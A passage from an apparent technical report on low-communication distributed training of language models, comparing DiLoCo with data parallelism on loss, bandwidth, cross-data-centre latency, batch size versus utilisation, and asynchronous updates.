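| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's loss relative to data parallelism rises with the number of groups and falls with the size of the model. In further tests on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo reached a lower loss than data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication.

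Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. With data parallelism, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by only 5.4%. At that rate, the 1.1% penalty for eight groups corresponds to about a fifth of the run's compute, and the penalty for four groups corresponds to about 5%.

DiLoCo's outer optimizer lowers the loss even with a single group of chips, where there is no traffic between groups to save, so part of DiLoCo's advantage is unrelated to communication. A developer with one fast cluster could use the outer optimizer too. Splitting the chips into two or more groups raised the loss at every size in the table, compared with a single group.

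In 2026, Douillard and colleagues reported results for more groups at larger model sizes. With eight groups, they matched data parallelism on benchmarks for dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and for MoE models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. However, benchmark averages are a coarser measure than loss, so they could hide a penalty of around 1%.

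Less frequent exchanges can also reduce how much a model learns. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a two-machine test in which exchanging every 512 steps instead of every 128 cut traffic from 94 GB to 24 GB but raised perplexity from 35.4 to 36.4. Ordinary data parallelism reached 34.1. With four machines, DiLoCo at 128 steps did slightly better than data parallelism, so the penalty isn't consistent at this small scale.

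### Training across several data centres

Distance adds a delay that no network equipment can remove. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the delay of a single message inside a cluster at around 1 microsecond, about 5,000 times less.

The effect of latency between sites depends on how often they have to wait for each other. With one gradient exchange per 1.74-second step, a 5-millisecond delay would slow training by only about 0.3%. Tensor parallelism in a 100-layer model needs 400 all-reduces per micro-batch, so the same delay would add at least 2 seconds to each micro-batch. Developers therefore have to keep each copy of the model at one site and use only data parallelism or DiLoCo between sites, for which bandwidth is a bigger problem than latency.

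Douillard and colleagues at Google expect pretraining to spread to distant sites. They write that methods like DiLoCo will then become necessary because bandwidth and reliable hardware will be scarce. They also tested using spare chips at other locations. Four groups of chips trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout, and additional groups joined for part of the run, with total FLOP held constant. Adding twelve groups cut training time by 38% with DiLoCo and 20% with data parallelism. Adding one group cut it by 10% with DiLoCo but increased it by 7% with data parallelism.

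This experiment used a much smaller model than a frontier run would, and the researchers simulated the changing supply of chips. It supports the idea that distant chips can contribute to a run, but it doesn't establish how much a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would lose by being trained this way.

### Higher utilisation, less learning

Essential AI points out that a larger batch can raise MFU and at the same time increase the FLOP needed for a given loss. The 70-billion-parameter example shows how. Suppose 16,384 H100s compute at half their peak speed and none of the 0.175-second gradient exchange overlaps with computation. Let the critical batch size, in the 2018 sense, be 16.8 million tokens. The 2018 formula then gives the data needed to reach the same loss with each batch:

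| Batch (million tokens) | MFU | FLOP needed for the same loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 28% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 8.4 | 36% | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 16.8 | 42% | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| 33.6 | 45% | 2.4 | 1.46 |

The largest batch raises MFU by 64%, but the run needs 2.4 times the FLOP and takes 46% longer. Doubling the smallest batch is worthwhile because training finishes 7% sooner, even though each FLOP achieves less. Increasing the batch further would raise utilisation but slow the run. If engineers overlapped more of the communication with computation, the best batch would be smaller, so better software would save data as well as time.

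DiLoCo leaves much of this communication in place. If the 512 replicas in the example formed eight groups, the 64 replicas in each group would still average gradients at every step. In a ring, that exchange would take 0.172 seconds instead of 0.175. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism within each replica would not change. The latency wall would not move either unless the total batch grew, because the run would have the same number of steps and each step would still pass through every layer in turn. DiLoCo mainly reduces traffic on the slow links between groups, so it helps most when a run spans several sites.

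Both methods can therefore reduce the amount of efficiency work a developer needs, but neither removes it. Increasing the batch size barely reduces learning per FLOP while the batch stays below the critical size, and DiLoCo seems to reduce it only slightly with two groups and a model of several billion parameters. Further increases in batch size or the number of groups raise utilisation but lower learning per FLOP.

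Keeping chips busier can make the trained model worse, as a test by Douillard and colleagues shows. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU running at different speeds. When all eight groups of chips waited for one another, 84% of chip time was useful and the model averaged 54.4 on text tasks and 37.6 on image tasks. When the central program accepted an update from any one group without waiting, useful time rose to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short wait for slower groups raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and kept useful time at 100%.
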